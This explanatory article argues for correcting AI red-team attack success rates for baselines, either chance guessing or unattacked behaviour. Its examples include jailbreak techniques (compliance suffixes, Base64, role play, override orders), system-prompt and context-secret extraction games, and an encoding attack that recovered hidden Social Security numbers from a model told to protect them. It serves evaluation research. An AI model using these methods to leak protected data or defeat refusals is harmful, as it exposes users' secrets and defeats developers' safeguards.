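# Advantage over random guessing as a measure of red-team success in AI safety evaluations

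## Attack success rates, baselines and the cryptographic meaning of advantage

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out what makes it misbehave. To attack chatbots and other generative systems, a tester or a second model usually writes prompts meant to elicit output the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. Testers used to do this mainly to learn which attacks work and how. Increasingly they also quantify the results, usually with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. Developers and researchers rely on ASR when they claim that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard helped, or that a new attack beats the old ones.

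Cryptographers measure an attacker by its advantage, which is its probability of success minus the probability of succeeding by blind guessing. Whether AI safety evaluations should use a similar measure is an open question, and answering it requires being clear about what each of those two probabilities means.

### How testers arrive at an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the procedure for jailbreaks, the most familiar kind of attack. The tester starts with a set of base prompts, which are harmful requests that the system ought to refuse. A jailbreak changes a base prompt so that the system is more likely to comply. It might add a suffix telling the system to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. A judge then scores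 the response against the original request, giving 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for fixed phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a work on automated red teaming, calculates ASR as successful attacks divided by attempted attacks, with a language model deciding which responses are unsafe.

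Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests unaltered, and the judge marks 5 of the responses as unsafe. When the tester adds the suffix to the same requests, the judge marks 40 as unsafe. The ASR of the suffix attack is 40%, and the unattacked baseline, the rate of unsafe responses without an attack, is 5%. Both rates are measured the same way, because the definition that Chouldechova and colleagues use treats the unaltered prompt as a special case, a transformation that changes nothing.

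The 40% depends on how the tester counts. If each request gets ten tries instead of one, and one success is enough, the rate can only stay the same or rise. The rate also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff can change the ASR and, in one comparison, which model looks more robust.

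Even with an agreed way of counting successes and a perfect judge, an attack success rate doesn't show how much better the attack did than random guessing. A 40% success rate is impressive when the task is to extract a written recipe, since random text is almost never a recipe, but on yes-or-no questions it is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

### The guessing game

Encryption poses the same difficulty in a very simple form. Cryptographers usually model it as a game between an adversary (the attacking algorithm) and a challenger who runs the encryption. *Symmetric Encryption*, a chapter of Bellare and Rogaway's lecture notes, presents the game roughly as follows.

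1. The challenger picks a secret key and flips a fair coin.
2. The adversary, who does not know the key, submits two messages of equal length, a left one and a right one.
3. The challenger encrypts the left message if the coin came up heads and the right message if it came up tails, and hands over the result, the ciphertext.
4. The adversary may submit more pairs, choosing each in light of the earlier replies. The challenger sticks to the same side throughout.
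5. The adversary says which side the challenger has been encrypting.

The two messages must be the same length because a ciphertext normally reveals the length of the message. Otherwise, an adversary could win by submitting one short message and one long one.

An adversary who ignores the ciphertext and guesses at random wins this game half the time, as does one who always answers "left". Any adversary would win half the time if the encryption leaked nothing, so a 50% success rate is no evidence of a break.

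By contrast, the attack on ECB mode is a real break. This simple way to encrypt a long message cuts it into blocks and encrypts each one separately under the same key, so equal blocks produce equal ciphertext. The adversary submits one message made of two identical blocks and another made of two different blocks, then checks whether the two halves of the ciphertext match. It wins every time with a single query, without finding the key or deciphering anything it did not write itself. This is why cryptographers do not ask only whether an attacker can recover the key. A later version of *Symmetric Encryption* gives the example of a missile command centre that sends only "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext and then a launch can read every later order.

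The idea goes back to Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*. They wanted two people to be able to play cards over the telephone. The public-key encryption of the day made the whole message hard to recover but could still leak part of it, and a leaked suit or colour would ruin the game. To define "no leak", they considered a yes-or-no property of the message that holds with probability p, where p is at least one half. Anyone can guess "yes" without seeing the ciphertext and be right with probability p. An adversary has an "ε advantage" if it guesses correctly with probability greater than p + ε after seeing the ciphertext.

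The baseline in this early definition was already the best blind guess, which is right half the time only when the two answers are equally likely. If a client's orders to a stockbroker are "buy" nine times out of ten, an eavesdropper who guesses 90% of them correctly has no advantage, because always guessing "buy" would do as well.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, the journal version, extended this from yes-or-no properties to any function of the message. Their definition, semantic security, requires that an adversary who sees the ciphertext do essentially no better at guessing the function's value than one who does not. The same article contains the ancestor of the two-message game, in which a "message-finder" looks for two messages whose encryptions a "line-tapper" can tell apart. It also proves that a scheme that passes the two-message test is semantically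 secure, so a game about a single coin can be used to test security against an eavesdropper who wants to learn any function of the message.

These definitions describe what happens as keys grow longer, for adversaries with feasible computing power, but choosing a key length requires specific numbers. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000; the full version of a 1997 conference paper) supplied them for common encryption methods by proving upper bounds on adversaries' success and giving attacks that match the bounds. In this approach, called concrete security, a claim always states the advantage together with the adversary's running time, number of queries and total query length, because an advantage of 0.01 after one query is a very different finding from the same advantage after a billion.

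### The forms of advantage and how they relate

A general definition comes from Lee (2024), in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*. Write P for the adversary's probability of success. Write G for the baseline, the highest success probability that any "dummy" adversary can reach, where a dummy is one whose messages do not depend on anything it has received. Then

advantage = P − G.

In the coin game G is 1/2. A perfect adversary there has an advantage of only 0.5, because P cannot exceed 1. Dividing by the largest gain possible removes that ceiling:

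normalised advantage = (P − G) / (1 − G).

This normalised advantage is 0 at the baseline and 1 for perfect success, whatever G is. For an attacker who knows the answer in a fraction k of cases and guesses blindly in the rest, it equals k. Such an attacker succeeds with probability P = k + (1 − k)G, and solving for k gives (P − G)/(1 − G). Goldwasser and Micali discuss Donald Johnson's suggestion of hiding one secret bit at a random position among the last 93 bits of a 100-bit number, with the first seven bits recording the position. If the encryption leaked those seven bits and just one of the other 93, an eavesdropper would know the secret one time in 93 and would have to guess otherwise. P would then be about 0.505, and the normalised advantage would be 1/93. Real attackers often have hunches rather than certainty, though, and for them k is only a convenient summary.

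With a fair coin the normalised form simplifies:

(P − 1/2) / (1/2) = 2P − 1.

Bellare and Rogaway define advantage as 2P − 1, where P is the adversary's probability of guessing correctly. Others use P − 1/2, so the same adversary can have an advantage of 0.2 in one paper and 0.1 in another.

There is one more form, which looks unrelated at first. Treat "the challenger encrypted the right-hand message" as the positive case. The adversary's true positive rate (TPR) is how often it answers "right" when that is correct, and its false positive rate (FPR) is how often it answers "right" when the challenger in fact encrypted the left. Each case comes up half the time, and the adversary wins by answering "right" in the positive case or "left" in the negative one, so

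P = ½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ × (TPR − FPR),

and therefore 2P − 1 = TPR − FPR. An adversary who answers "right" in 70% of the positive cases and 50% of the negative ones wins 60% of the time. Its advantage is 0.2 by either formula.

The last identity assumes a fair coin. Suppose instead that 90% of cases are positive, and that a detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The detector is right 90% of the time, but so is always guessing "positive", so P − G is zero, while TPR − FPR is still 0.8. The detector picks up a signal, but not one strong enough to beat always guessing "positive". Which measure is more useful depends on whether the 90% reflects how common positive cases are in the real world or only how the test was constructed.

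Many textbooks write the advantage in the coin game as |P − 1/2| because an adversary who is reliably wrong is as dangerous as one who is reliably right. If it loses every game, its owner can reverse each answer and win every game. Lee points out that reversing answers fails when there are more than two possibilities, and so counts anything below the baseline as zero advantage. With four options, knowing that an adversary is always wrong rules out one of them, and a random pick among the other three succeeds a third of the time, only slightly better than the baseline of a quarter. When the number of possible keys is astronomical, ruling out one gives practically no help.

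Recovering a key is what cryptographers call a search problem. A blind guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and a blind attempt to forge a digital signature also has a negligible chance of success. The guessing probability G is so close to zero in these problems that P − G, (P − G)/(1 − G) and P are nearly equal, and by convention the advantage is the success probability P. Asking a chatbot for a working recipe is much more like a search problem than a coin toss, at least if the judge rarely mistakes nonsense for a recipe.

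The size of G also affects how easily an observer can detect an advantage. Lee asks how many plays the observer needs to tell a real adversary from a dummy. For an advantage of ε, the number grows like 1/ε² in a coin game but only like 1/ε in a search game, where blind guessing never works. If the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes tens of thousands of plays in the coin game but only hundreds in the search game.

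An unskilled adversary can do much better than a dummy, however, because a dummy has to ignore what it receives. Lee gives a deliberately silly example in which the challenger picks a random 128-bit secret, sends it to the adversary, and asks for it back. The baseline is 2⁻¹²⁸, yet an adversary that repeats the message wins every time. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks is similar. A jailbreak on that chatbot has a huge advantage over blind guessing but may have none over the unattacked baseline. In the earlier example, with 40 unsafe responses under attack and 5 without, setting G to the unattacked rate of 0.05 gives an advantage of 0.35 and a normalised advantage of about 0.37.

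### One accuracy, three tests

The effect of the baseline is easiest to see when the success rate is fixed, for example when an attacker picks the right answer 60% of the time on each of three tests that differ only in the number of equally likely options.

| Options | Chance level G | P − G | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

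The raw rate is 60% in every row. On the know-or-guess reading, the attacker knows the answer 20% of the time when there are two options and nearly 60% of the time when there are a hundred. Both corrected figures approach the raw rate as the number of options grows.

### The question for safety evaluations

This arithmetic also applies outside encryption. People disagree about whether safety evaluators should subtract a baseline and, if so, which one.

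Some would subtract the chance level from an attack's success rate, as cryptographers do. *SoK* (2022) does this for privacy attacks on machine-learning models, which it treats as guessing games. One such attack is membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Others would subtract the rate observed when nobody attacks the system. This is close in spirit to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), where the baseline is the rate of invalid results that the system's own correctness condition already allows. Defenders of the raw rate would subtract nothing and report how often the harmful output appears. Still others would look beyond the test and measure uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Chouldechova and colleagues would have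 evaluators first settle which real-world quantity, or estimand, each rate is supposed to estimate, and check that the rate measures it validly, before comparing rates.

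## The case for reporting gains over guessing

Privacy researchers have reported advantage for attacks on machine-learning models since at least 2017. The attackers they study try to infer hidden information, such as whether a patient's record was in the training data or what a missing field in that record contains. People can often guess this information without using the model, so a high success rate alone does not show that the model leaked anything.

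### Subtracting what the attacker already knew

*SoK* gives the extreme example of a sensitive attribute that can take only one value. Any attacker who guesses that value has an ASR of 100% but learns nothing from the model. In a milder case, 95% of the patients in a dataset don't smoke, so the baseline is 0.95. An attacker who reaches 96% using the model has a normalised advantage of only (0.96 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2.

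*SoK* gives three reasons to prefer advantage to ASR. First, advantage is easy to interpret, since it measures how much an attacker gains from access to the system over prior knowledge alone. Second, it converts directly into other measures, including ASR, true and false positive rates, and the guarantees of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect a system's output. Third, for yes-or-no secrets, the advantage on an even mix of yes and no cases is an upper bound on the advantage for any other mix.

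The algebra behind that bound is short. Let a share π of the cases be positive, with π at least one half, so that always answering "positive" gives G = π. Then

P − G = (1 − π)(1 − FPR) − π(1 − TPR) ≤ (1 − π)(TPR − FPR).

Dividing by 1 − G, which equals 1 − π, shows that the normalised advantage cannot exceed TPR − FPR, which is what the fifty-fifty test measures. A tester who doesn't know how common positive cases are in the real world can therefore run a balanced test and treat the result as the worst case, as long as the attacker's TPR and FPR stay the same.

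The gain over guessing depends on what the baseline attacker knows. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) treats the baseline as a second attacker who is "uninformed" in some stated respect, usually because it has no access to the system's output. The evaluator describes this attacker in the same terms as the real one, including how much it knows about the population. In the smoking example, an attacker who knows the 95% figure has a baseline of 0.95, while one who knows only that the answer is yes or no has a baseline of 0.5. A real attacker who scores 95% has a normalised advantage of 0 over the first and 0.9 over the second.

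### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned membership inference into a game much like the coin game for encryption.

1. The challenger draws a training set of n records at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
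4. The adversary receives the record, access to the model, the number n and a description of the population, and says whether the record came from the training set.

The membership advantage is 2P − 1, which equals TPR − FPR.

In step 3, a fresh record may duplicate one in the training set, and the game still counts "member" as the wrong answer. Excluding such duplicates would give the adversary a hint that has nothing to do with the model. *SoK* illustrates this with a population in which half of all records are identical. The common record is almost certain to be in the training set, so under the exclusion rule a non-member is almost never the common record. An adversary that answers "member" whenever it sees the common record correctly identifies half the members with almost no false alarms, an advantage of nearly 0.5, without looking at the model. Under the rule that Yeom and colleagues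 chose, every record is equally likely to come from the training set or from a fresh draw from the population, so only the model can give the adversary an advantage.

Advantage is also related to a number that developers already track, the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. An adversary who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly has an advantage equal to that gap. If a model gets 99% of its training records right and 84% of new ones, this adversary has an advantage of 0.15, though its raw success rate is only 57.5%. Differential privacy provides an upper bound. With privacy parameter ε, no adversary's advantage can exceed e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Once ε passes 0.69, the bound is of no use because it exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage.

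To measure how well an attacker can guess missing attributes, Yeom and colleagues compare its success on people in the training data with its success on people outside it, using the model both times. The best guess without the model is not their main baseline. A model that has learned a true connection between smoking and lung disease helps an attacker guess about everyone, so they don't count that as a leak of training data. *SoK*'s general definition would count it, because the attacker gains from access to the model. Both approaches measure gains over a baseline, but only Yeom and colleagues' isolates the added risk to people in the training data.

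### More than two answers

An attacker often has to choose among many possibilities. In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper watches the timing and volume of someone's encrypted traffic and tries to work out which web page they are loading. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, observed that a 50% error rate means something very different with two candidate pages than with a hundred, and extended advantage to cover both. With L equally likely labels, random guessing has an error rate of R_G = (L − 1)/L. For an attacker with error rate R,

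advantage = |R_G − R| / R_G.

Since R = 1 − P and R_G = 1 − G, this equals the normalised advantage for any attacker who does at least as well as chance. If pages differ in popularity and the tester knows by how much, R_G becomes the error rate of always guessing the most popular page.

Cherubin scored defences by 1 minus the advantage, so a score of 1 means perfect privacy. One defence, Decoy Pages, loads a random second page in the background to obscure the traffic. He estimated that any attacker using known traffic features would be wrong at least 42.6% of the time when choosing among 100 pages, but only 14.7% of the time when deciding whether the victim had visited one particular page. Judged by raw error, the defence looks about three times worse at the second task. Its privacy score falls much less, from 0.43 to 0.29, because random guessing succeeds much more often in that task.

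### Designing a test so that the chance level is known

It may be impossible to say exactly what an attacker knew beforehand. *SoK* therefore proposes having the attacker choose between two equally likely values rather than reconstruct an arbitrary one, so that G, the chance of guessing correctly, is one half by design.

A coin flip sets the chance level at 50% only if the two options look alike to someone who cannot see the model. Membership tests on language models did not meet this condition. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple attacks with no knowledge of the model could reliably tell members from non-members in the benchmarks of the time, so the assumed chance level of 50% was wrong. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the comparison by using open models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints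 are public. Training data from before and after a checkpoint come from the same distribution, so the earlier data can serve as members and the later data as non-members for the model saved at that checkpoint.

A red-team test for leaked system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company places before a user's conversation, could use the same idea. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), which describes a tool that disguises sensitive details in prompts, defines a suitable game. The adversary submits two prompts, receives the disguised version of one chosen at random, and guesses which one it was. The two prompts must match in everything the tool is allowed to reveal, for the same reason that the two messages in the encryption game must have equal length. The game might be adapted to system prompts as follows.

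1. The tester writes pairs of system prompts that call for the same behaviour and have the same length and layout, but differ in one confidential detail, such as which of two suppliers the company uses.
2. For each trial, the tester flips a coin and installs one prompt of a pair.
3. The attacker, who has read both prompts, sends a fixed number of messages and reads the replies.
4. The attacker says which prompt is installed.

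The advantage over random guessing is 2P − 1, where P is the attacker's success rate. A second attacker, who reads both prompts but none of the replies, should win half the time. If it wins more often, something other than the model is revealing the answer. With 400 independent trials, the standard error of P is 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an advantage of about 0.1. If the secret is a password, the tester could draw it at random from 100 codes, so that a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

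Current practice is usually simpler. For example, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, 2026) reports raw rates. With the proposed defence in place, two attacks recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases and matched a substring of it in 1–9%. A random guess has a negligible chance of matching the exact prompt, but not necessarily of matching a substring, because many system prompts share stock phrases. An attacker who worked out the supplier's name without recovering the wording around it would not count towards either rate.

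### Secrets in a model's context

Assistants increasingly hold calendars, credentials and health records in their context, the text available to a model when it answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary replies reveal such secrets even when the model refuses to disclose them. The test is a predicate inference game, in which a predicate is a yes-or-no question about the context. The attacker first practises on the same public model with secrets of its own choosing, and trains a small language model, the decoder, to read them from the replies. The challenger then picks a context at random, and the attacker sends permitted prompts, reads the replies and answers the question.

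In the main experiment, the secret was a random number of one to eight digits, and the model had instructions never to reveal it. The prompts were harmless, such as a request for 20 random four-digit numbers. The team tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They drew 1,000 secrets for each model and length, and scored the decoder on a held-out tenth. Random guessing gets each digit right 10% of the time and a whole N-digit number right with probability 10⁻ᴺ.

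The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret, so a conventional red-team report would have given an attack success rate of zero. The decoder nevertheless recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight-digit secrets, it still got 41% of individual digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked far less. These are the best results across many prompts and decoders, so they somewhat overstate the attacker's success, but decoders trained on shuffled secrets gained at most 0.02 over chance.

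Fairoze and colleagues suggest suppression is the cause. A model told to protect 42 tends to leave 42 out of its "random" numbers, and the decoder detects the omission. On Claude Opus 4.6, a long, emphatic confidentiality policy raised the decoder's accuracy on two-digit secrets to 64% per digit, compared with 5% for a terse instruction to keep the secret private.

In a second experiment, the task was to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a particular fact about a user, such as a health condition, in its context when it wrote a routine text. Success was measured explicitly as advantage, TPR − FPR. The trained attacker reached 0.319, while a language-model judge that looked for explicit repetition of the fact reached 0.058. Part of that gap comes from the attacker's higher FPR, which its TPR of 0.638 implies was about 0.32. When Fairoze and colleagues held the attacker to the judge's FPR of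 0.024, its TPR was 0.140 against the judge's 0.082, so its advantage was about twice the judge's rather than five times. The experiment covered 15 facts about a single user.

Another attack targeted a personal assistant holding a random nine-digit Social Security number, using prompts that told the model to encode each digit as a number of exclamation marks. The attack recovered the full number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 52 of 70 trials. A random guess would be right one time in a billion, so this success rate needs no correction for chance.

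### Other chance-corrected tests

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave each model a secret word, told it not to hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A guesser, by default the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that went with a given word. No story contained its secret word, but the guesser was right 79.3% of the time for Llama 4 and 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, against a chance level of 50%. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most models wrote so conspicuously about other things that the guesser's accuracy fell far below 50%. An attacker who expects this can reverse the guesses and be right well over half the time.

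Raw rates from these experiments look quite different on the normalised scale:

| Attack | Chance | Raw rate | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code, Claude Opus 4.6 (Fairoze and colleagues) | 0.01% | 82% | 0.82 |
| Single digits of an eight-digit code, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Fairoze and colleagues) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| Which of two stories, Llama 4 (Holtzman and West) | 50% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
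| Which of two stories, GPT-5.4 told to avoid associations (Holtzman and West) | 50% | 8.8% | −0.82 |

A two-option test also favors the attacker, because one of the options is the right answer. When Holtzman and West had the guesser name the word freely, with up to 20 tries, it succeeded for only 8 of 30 Llama 4 stories. Their significance levels also call for some caution, because the 420 comparisons per model come from just 15 secret words paired in every possible way and so are far from independent. They read GPT-5.4's score of 41.9% under the ordinary instruction as an inverted signal, but it could reflect the quirks of a few words, since its guesser was always right about "entropy" and never about "bracket".

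Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, apply the normalised formula directly. A model sees a list of 10 to 12 words, one of them secret, and writes a short message that should show an ally it knows the secret without giving it away to an eavesdropper. If the eavesdropper assigns the secret word probability p and the list has |W| words, then

leakage = (p − 1/|W|) / (1 − 1/|W|),

with negative values set to zero. Average leakage was 69% for Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for GPT-5.4 and 34% for human players. A random unrelated word scored about 8%, although it should reveal nothing. Setting negative values to zero probably explains much of this, since messages that happen to mislead the eavesdropper no longer cancel those that happen to help. A chance-corrected score can therefore have a chance level above zero, and Avsian and Heck were right to measure it.

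Other evaluations leave readers to correct for guessing themselves. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports the plain accuracy of an auditor's guesses about what a model is hiding, both for a secret word and for the user's gender. An accuracy of 50% would be impressive for the word, but guessing would score about the same for the gender. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of 15 membership attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters, doesn't subtract the chance score either, but its measures have fixed chance levels. One is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The other is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%, where guessing scores 5%. Reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate also answers a common criticism of average advantage,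 that it can hide an attack which is reliable against a few people.

### Secrets without a known prior

The method works best when the tester chooses the secret at random. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that real PINs and Social Security numbers have structure that could help or hinder an attacker. Their decoder also requires the secret's length. They did not attempt free-text secrets because their construction assumes a finite list of possible values.

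Testers can sometimes build a substitute for the missing prior. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that disguise a firm's prices and costs before its questions reach a cloud model. Real firms' costs are not public, so the researchers invented firms based on published industry statistics and compared the attacker with one who guesses from those statistics alone. After a single prompt, three of the four disguises held the attacker's gain in recovering profit margins to between −0.6 and +4.4 percentage points. When the attacker linked 16 prompts from the same firm, it recovered 59.4% of margins under one of those three disguises, up from 25.0%. Most of the gains persisted when the attacker was given a prior from a different model of the population, which is some evidence that the results don't depend on one set of assumptions.

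When answers are free text, a tester can at least measure how nonsense would score. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) scored filler text as if it were a decryption. Exact matches were practically zero, but a measure of textual similarity gave the filler about 0.18, which serves as the benchmark's floor for a completely wrong answer. This floor corrects for a lenient scoring rule, but it doesn't show what an informed person would have guessed.

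Many red-team goals involve no secret. When an attacker asks a chatbot for a working nerve agent recipe, the tester has not drawn the answer from a list of equally likely ones, and the attacker does not have to identify anything the model is hiding. This is a search problem, and subtracting the chance level barely changes the measured success rate.

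## The case for subtracting what the system does without an attack

When blind guessing almost never works, a more natural baseline for a jailbreak is the same system's response to the same request without the jailbreak. If the system would have given a response anyway, counting it as a successful attack credits the attacker with a flaw that was already there.

### A security game with ordinary failure as its baseline

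In March 2026 Federico Villa and colleagues adapted the cryptographers' game to AI systems in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They describe a system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that takes a prompt and a context, such as a system prompt or a tool's output, and produces a result. A yes-or-no condition, φ, is true when the result is valid for that prompt and context, meaning correct, useful and harmless. Nobody can program φ, and users, developers and regulators may disagree about it, but the definitions work as long as it is fixed.

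The completeness game describes the system when nobody is attacking it.

1. The learning procedure produces a model.
2. An algorithm B, which can read the available data but not the model, writes a prompt and a context.
3. The system produces a result.
4. The game returns 1 if φ is true of the result.

The system is p-complete if the game returns 1 with probability at least p for every efficient B. In the security game an adversary writes the prompt and the context, and it wins if φ is false. The adversary may also be able to inspect the model, query it or tamper with its training data, depending on the threat under study. A further condition rules out trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The advantage is

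Adv = Pr[attack wins] − (1 − p).

The baseline for a p-complete system is 1 − p, which is how often the system goes wrong without an attack. For a 0.95-complete system, that is 0.05. The baseline of one half in the encryption game is instead the success rate of random guessing.

A system that often fails can still be secure in this sense. If it fails 50% of the time without an attack and an adversary raises that to 52%, the adversary's advantage is only 0.02. Villa and colleagues deliberately treat harm that arises without an attacker as a safety problem and harm that an attacker causes as a security problem. The advantage measures only the security problem.

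In the formula, φ requires usefulness as well as harmlessness. An assistant fails it by answering "what is my next meeting?" with "it is the one which follows your current meeting", or by refusing every question. A low p may therefore reflect unhelpful answers or bad arithmetic rather than dangerous output, and subtracting that general failure rate from a rate of harmful responses would give a meaningless number. The definitions allow φ to be split into separate conditions for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a jailbreak test can use the harmlessness condition on both sides of the subtraction.

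The other difficulty is that 1 − p is a worst case. The guarantee has to hold for every B, including one that writes the most troublesome prompts anyone could produce without access to the model. Villa and colleagues mean the completeness game to describe use without malice, but their definition allows B to copy a well-known jailbreak off the internet. On a literal reading, the baseline would include the effect of every off-the-shelf jailbreak, and the advantage would measure only what an attacker gains from access to this particular model. To measure what off-the-shelf jailbreaks add, testers need a narrower baseline, such as how often the system fails on a fixed list of plain requests.

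### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for the AI industry, has built a test on this plan. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) starts from 264 plain harmful requests, called seeds, across eleven hazards. The seeds come from about 12,000 public practice prompts for AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark. The team sent these prompts to twelve systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. It then ranked them by how many systems had responded safely and took the top 75 for each hazard. From these, two reviewers picked 24 per hazard that were short, direct and easy to turn into jailbreaks. The seeds therefore ask for things that systems sometimes provide, but most systems still have a safeguard for a jailbreak to break.

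The team sent every seed to eight open-weight systems, first as written and then in jailbroken form. The benchmark has twelve attacks, all known techniques that fit in a single message, such as role play or encoding. The results cover eleven, because the judge could not reliably assess responses to the twelfth. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them.

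The judge, a group of language models, gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most hazards, a response counts as unsafe if either score is 2. For privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help applies.

The headline measure is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share of safe responses under attack. Because every response is either safe or unsafe, this is the same as P − G, where P is the unsafe rate under attack and G is the unattacked baseline. Over all systems, hazards and attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The normalised version is

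(0.1865 − 0.1108) / (1 − 0.1108) ≈ 0.085.

The attack success rate was 18.65%, but plain requests without jailbreaks already produced about 59% of that rate. Reporting the 18.65% alone would credit the jailbreaks with more than twice what they added.

The baseline matters even more for the weaker attacks. Role-play and template attacks had a mean unsafe rate of 35.7%, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format had a rate of 32.8%. The rates for encoding tricks, direct orders to override the rules and small perturbations of the text ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. A 12% rate is less than one percentage point above the overall baseline of 11.08% for simply asking. Without that comparison, the attack would seem to be a modest but real threat that succeeds about once in eight attempts.

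### What a net difference hides

A gap of 7.57 points does not mean that the jailbreaks changed 7.57% of the responses. They can turn safe responses into unsafe ones, but they can also do the reverse, for instance by confusing the system. Let u be the share of safe responses that become unsafe under attack, and s the share of unsafe responses that become safe. Then

P − G = (1 − G)u − Gs.

If the jailbreaks never made a response safer, s would be 0 and u would equal the normalised gap, 0.085. If they made half of the unsafe responses safe, u would have to be about 0.147 to produce the same gap. An attacker who sent the plain request first and the jailbreak second would then succeed about 24% of the time, more often than with either request alone. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) list changes from safe to unsafe and from unsafe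 to safe among the quantities worth examining. In their view, many changes in both directions suggest that a system's ordinary safety and its resistance to attack are largely independent.

The subtraction also compares a tuned attack with an untuned request. For each attack, Maple and colleagues tried a range of published settings on separate development prompts and kept the most successful, but they did not search for the most effective plain wording. They also sent each plain request as a single, separate query, although Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that repeated sampling can bring out unsafe behaviour despite an initial refusal.

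### Equal rates under attack, unequal gaps

The MLCommons results for each hazard show how much the choice between a raw rate and a difference can matter. The last column below applies the normalised formula to each row.

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Resilience Gap (points) | (P − G)/(1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 | 0.153 |
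| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 | 0.147 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 | 0.127 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 | 0.103 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 | 0.101 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 | 0.100 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 | 0.094 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 | 0.050 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 | 0.035 |
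| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 | 0.023 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 | −0.033 |

Violent Crimes and Sexual Content look equally exposed under attack, with raw rates one point apart. Their gaps differ by nearly 18 points, almost entirely because of the baselines, and this difference points to separate problems. The systems nearly always refuse a plain request for help with a violent crime, and the jailbreaks defeat that refusal about 15% of the time. For sexual content the jailbreaks add nothing, so a developer who wanted fewer unsafe responses there would do better to work on how the system handles plain requests.

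Maple and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much refusal a jailbreak can bypass, which is greatest for the hazards that systems refuse most reliably when asked plainly. They add that the gap is an absolute difference, so hazards with high baselines have less room to rise. But limited room can't be the main reason for the spread, because the normalised gaps, which are divided by 1 − G to correct for it, still run from −0.033 to 0.153.

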